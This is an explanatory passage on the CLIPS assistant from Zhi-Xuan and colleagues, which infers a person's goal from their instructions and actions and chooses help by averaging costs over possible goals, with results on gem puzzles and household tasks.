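Here $w_i$ is the probability of hypothesis *i* about the person's goal and plan, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the cost of reaching that goal if the assistant takes action *a* first. Suppose a person wants gem A with a probability of 0.4, B with 0.3 or C with 0.3. With invented costs, the assistant can unlock one of two doors:

| Door to unlock | Cost if the goal is A | Cost if it is B | Cost if it is C | Expected cost |
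|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Door 2 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

An assistant that trusted its top guess would unlock door 1. CLIPS would unlock door 2, which is more likely to help.

The assistant, CLIPS, faces a similar choice in one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles. The person asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two, and CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. In another puzzle, the person asks for a yellow key while going to pick up a red one. CLIPS infers that the goal is one of the three gems on the left and fetches the yellow key on that side, without needing to know which of the three it is.

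CLIPS also updates its probabilities using only what the person does and says, not what it does itself. It assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, so if it counted its own actions as evidence, then after standing still it might infer that the person wanted something that required no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in a two-player version of Doors, Keys & Gems, and on 25 simulated household tasks, such as setting a table. In each gem puzzle, the person gave one instruction. The table compares CLIPS with versions that used only the instruction or only the person's actions, with an assistant that took the instruction literally, and with GPT-4V. It also includes the answers of 100 people who each saw 15 of the puzzles. Precision is the share of the chosen forms of help that were right, and recall is the share of the right forms of help that were chosen.

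| Gem puzzles | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant | n/a | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V (2023) | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.26 | n/a |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | n/a |

With four possible gems, guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the person's actions alone gave little information about it. One ambiguous sentence made the goal much easier to infer. CLIPS almost always chose the right help, although it gave the true goal an average probability of only 0.74, partly because some puzzles don't contain enough information to identify the goal. In the household tasks, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of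 1.00.

These results show that an assistant can be useful without being sure of the goal. The researchers didn't test a version of CLIPS that acted only on the most probable goal, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from averaging over the posterior. The tests also used a simulated person who planned jointly with the assistant, as CLIPS assumes, and had no false beliefs.

The same rule could be used when the observer can't tell whether a goal or a false belief explains an action. Suppose an assistant knows the key is in box R and sees the player step left, to −1. The player may want the free gem, or may want the locked gem and be certain the key is in L. Telling the player where the key is would save 3 actions in the second case and none in the first. If speaking counts as one action, the assistant should speak whenever the second explanation has a probability above one third,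 without having to decide which explanation is true.

But averaging still requires a prior. If two explanations always predict the same actions, the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value, and the choice of help may depend on that ratio. In the worst case, an assistant might give equal weight to a reward function and its exact opposite. Each action would be as bad under one as it was good under the other, so its expected value would be zero. CLIPS can give useful help because it considers only goals that a person might plausibly have, and many of those goals call for the same help.
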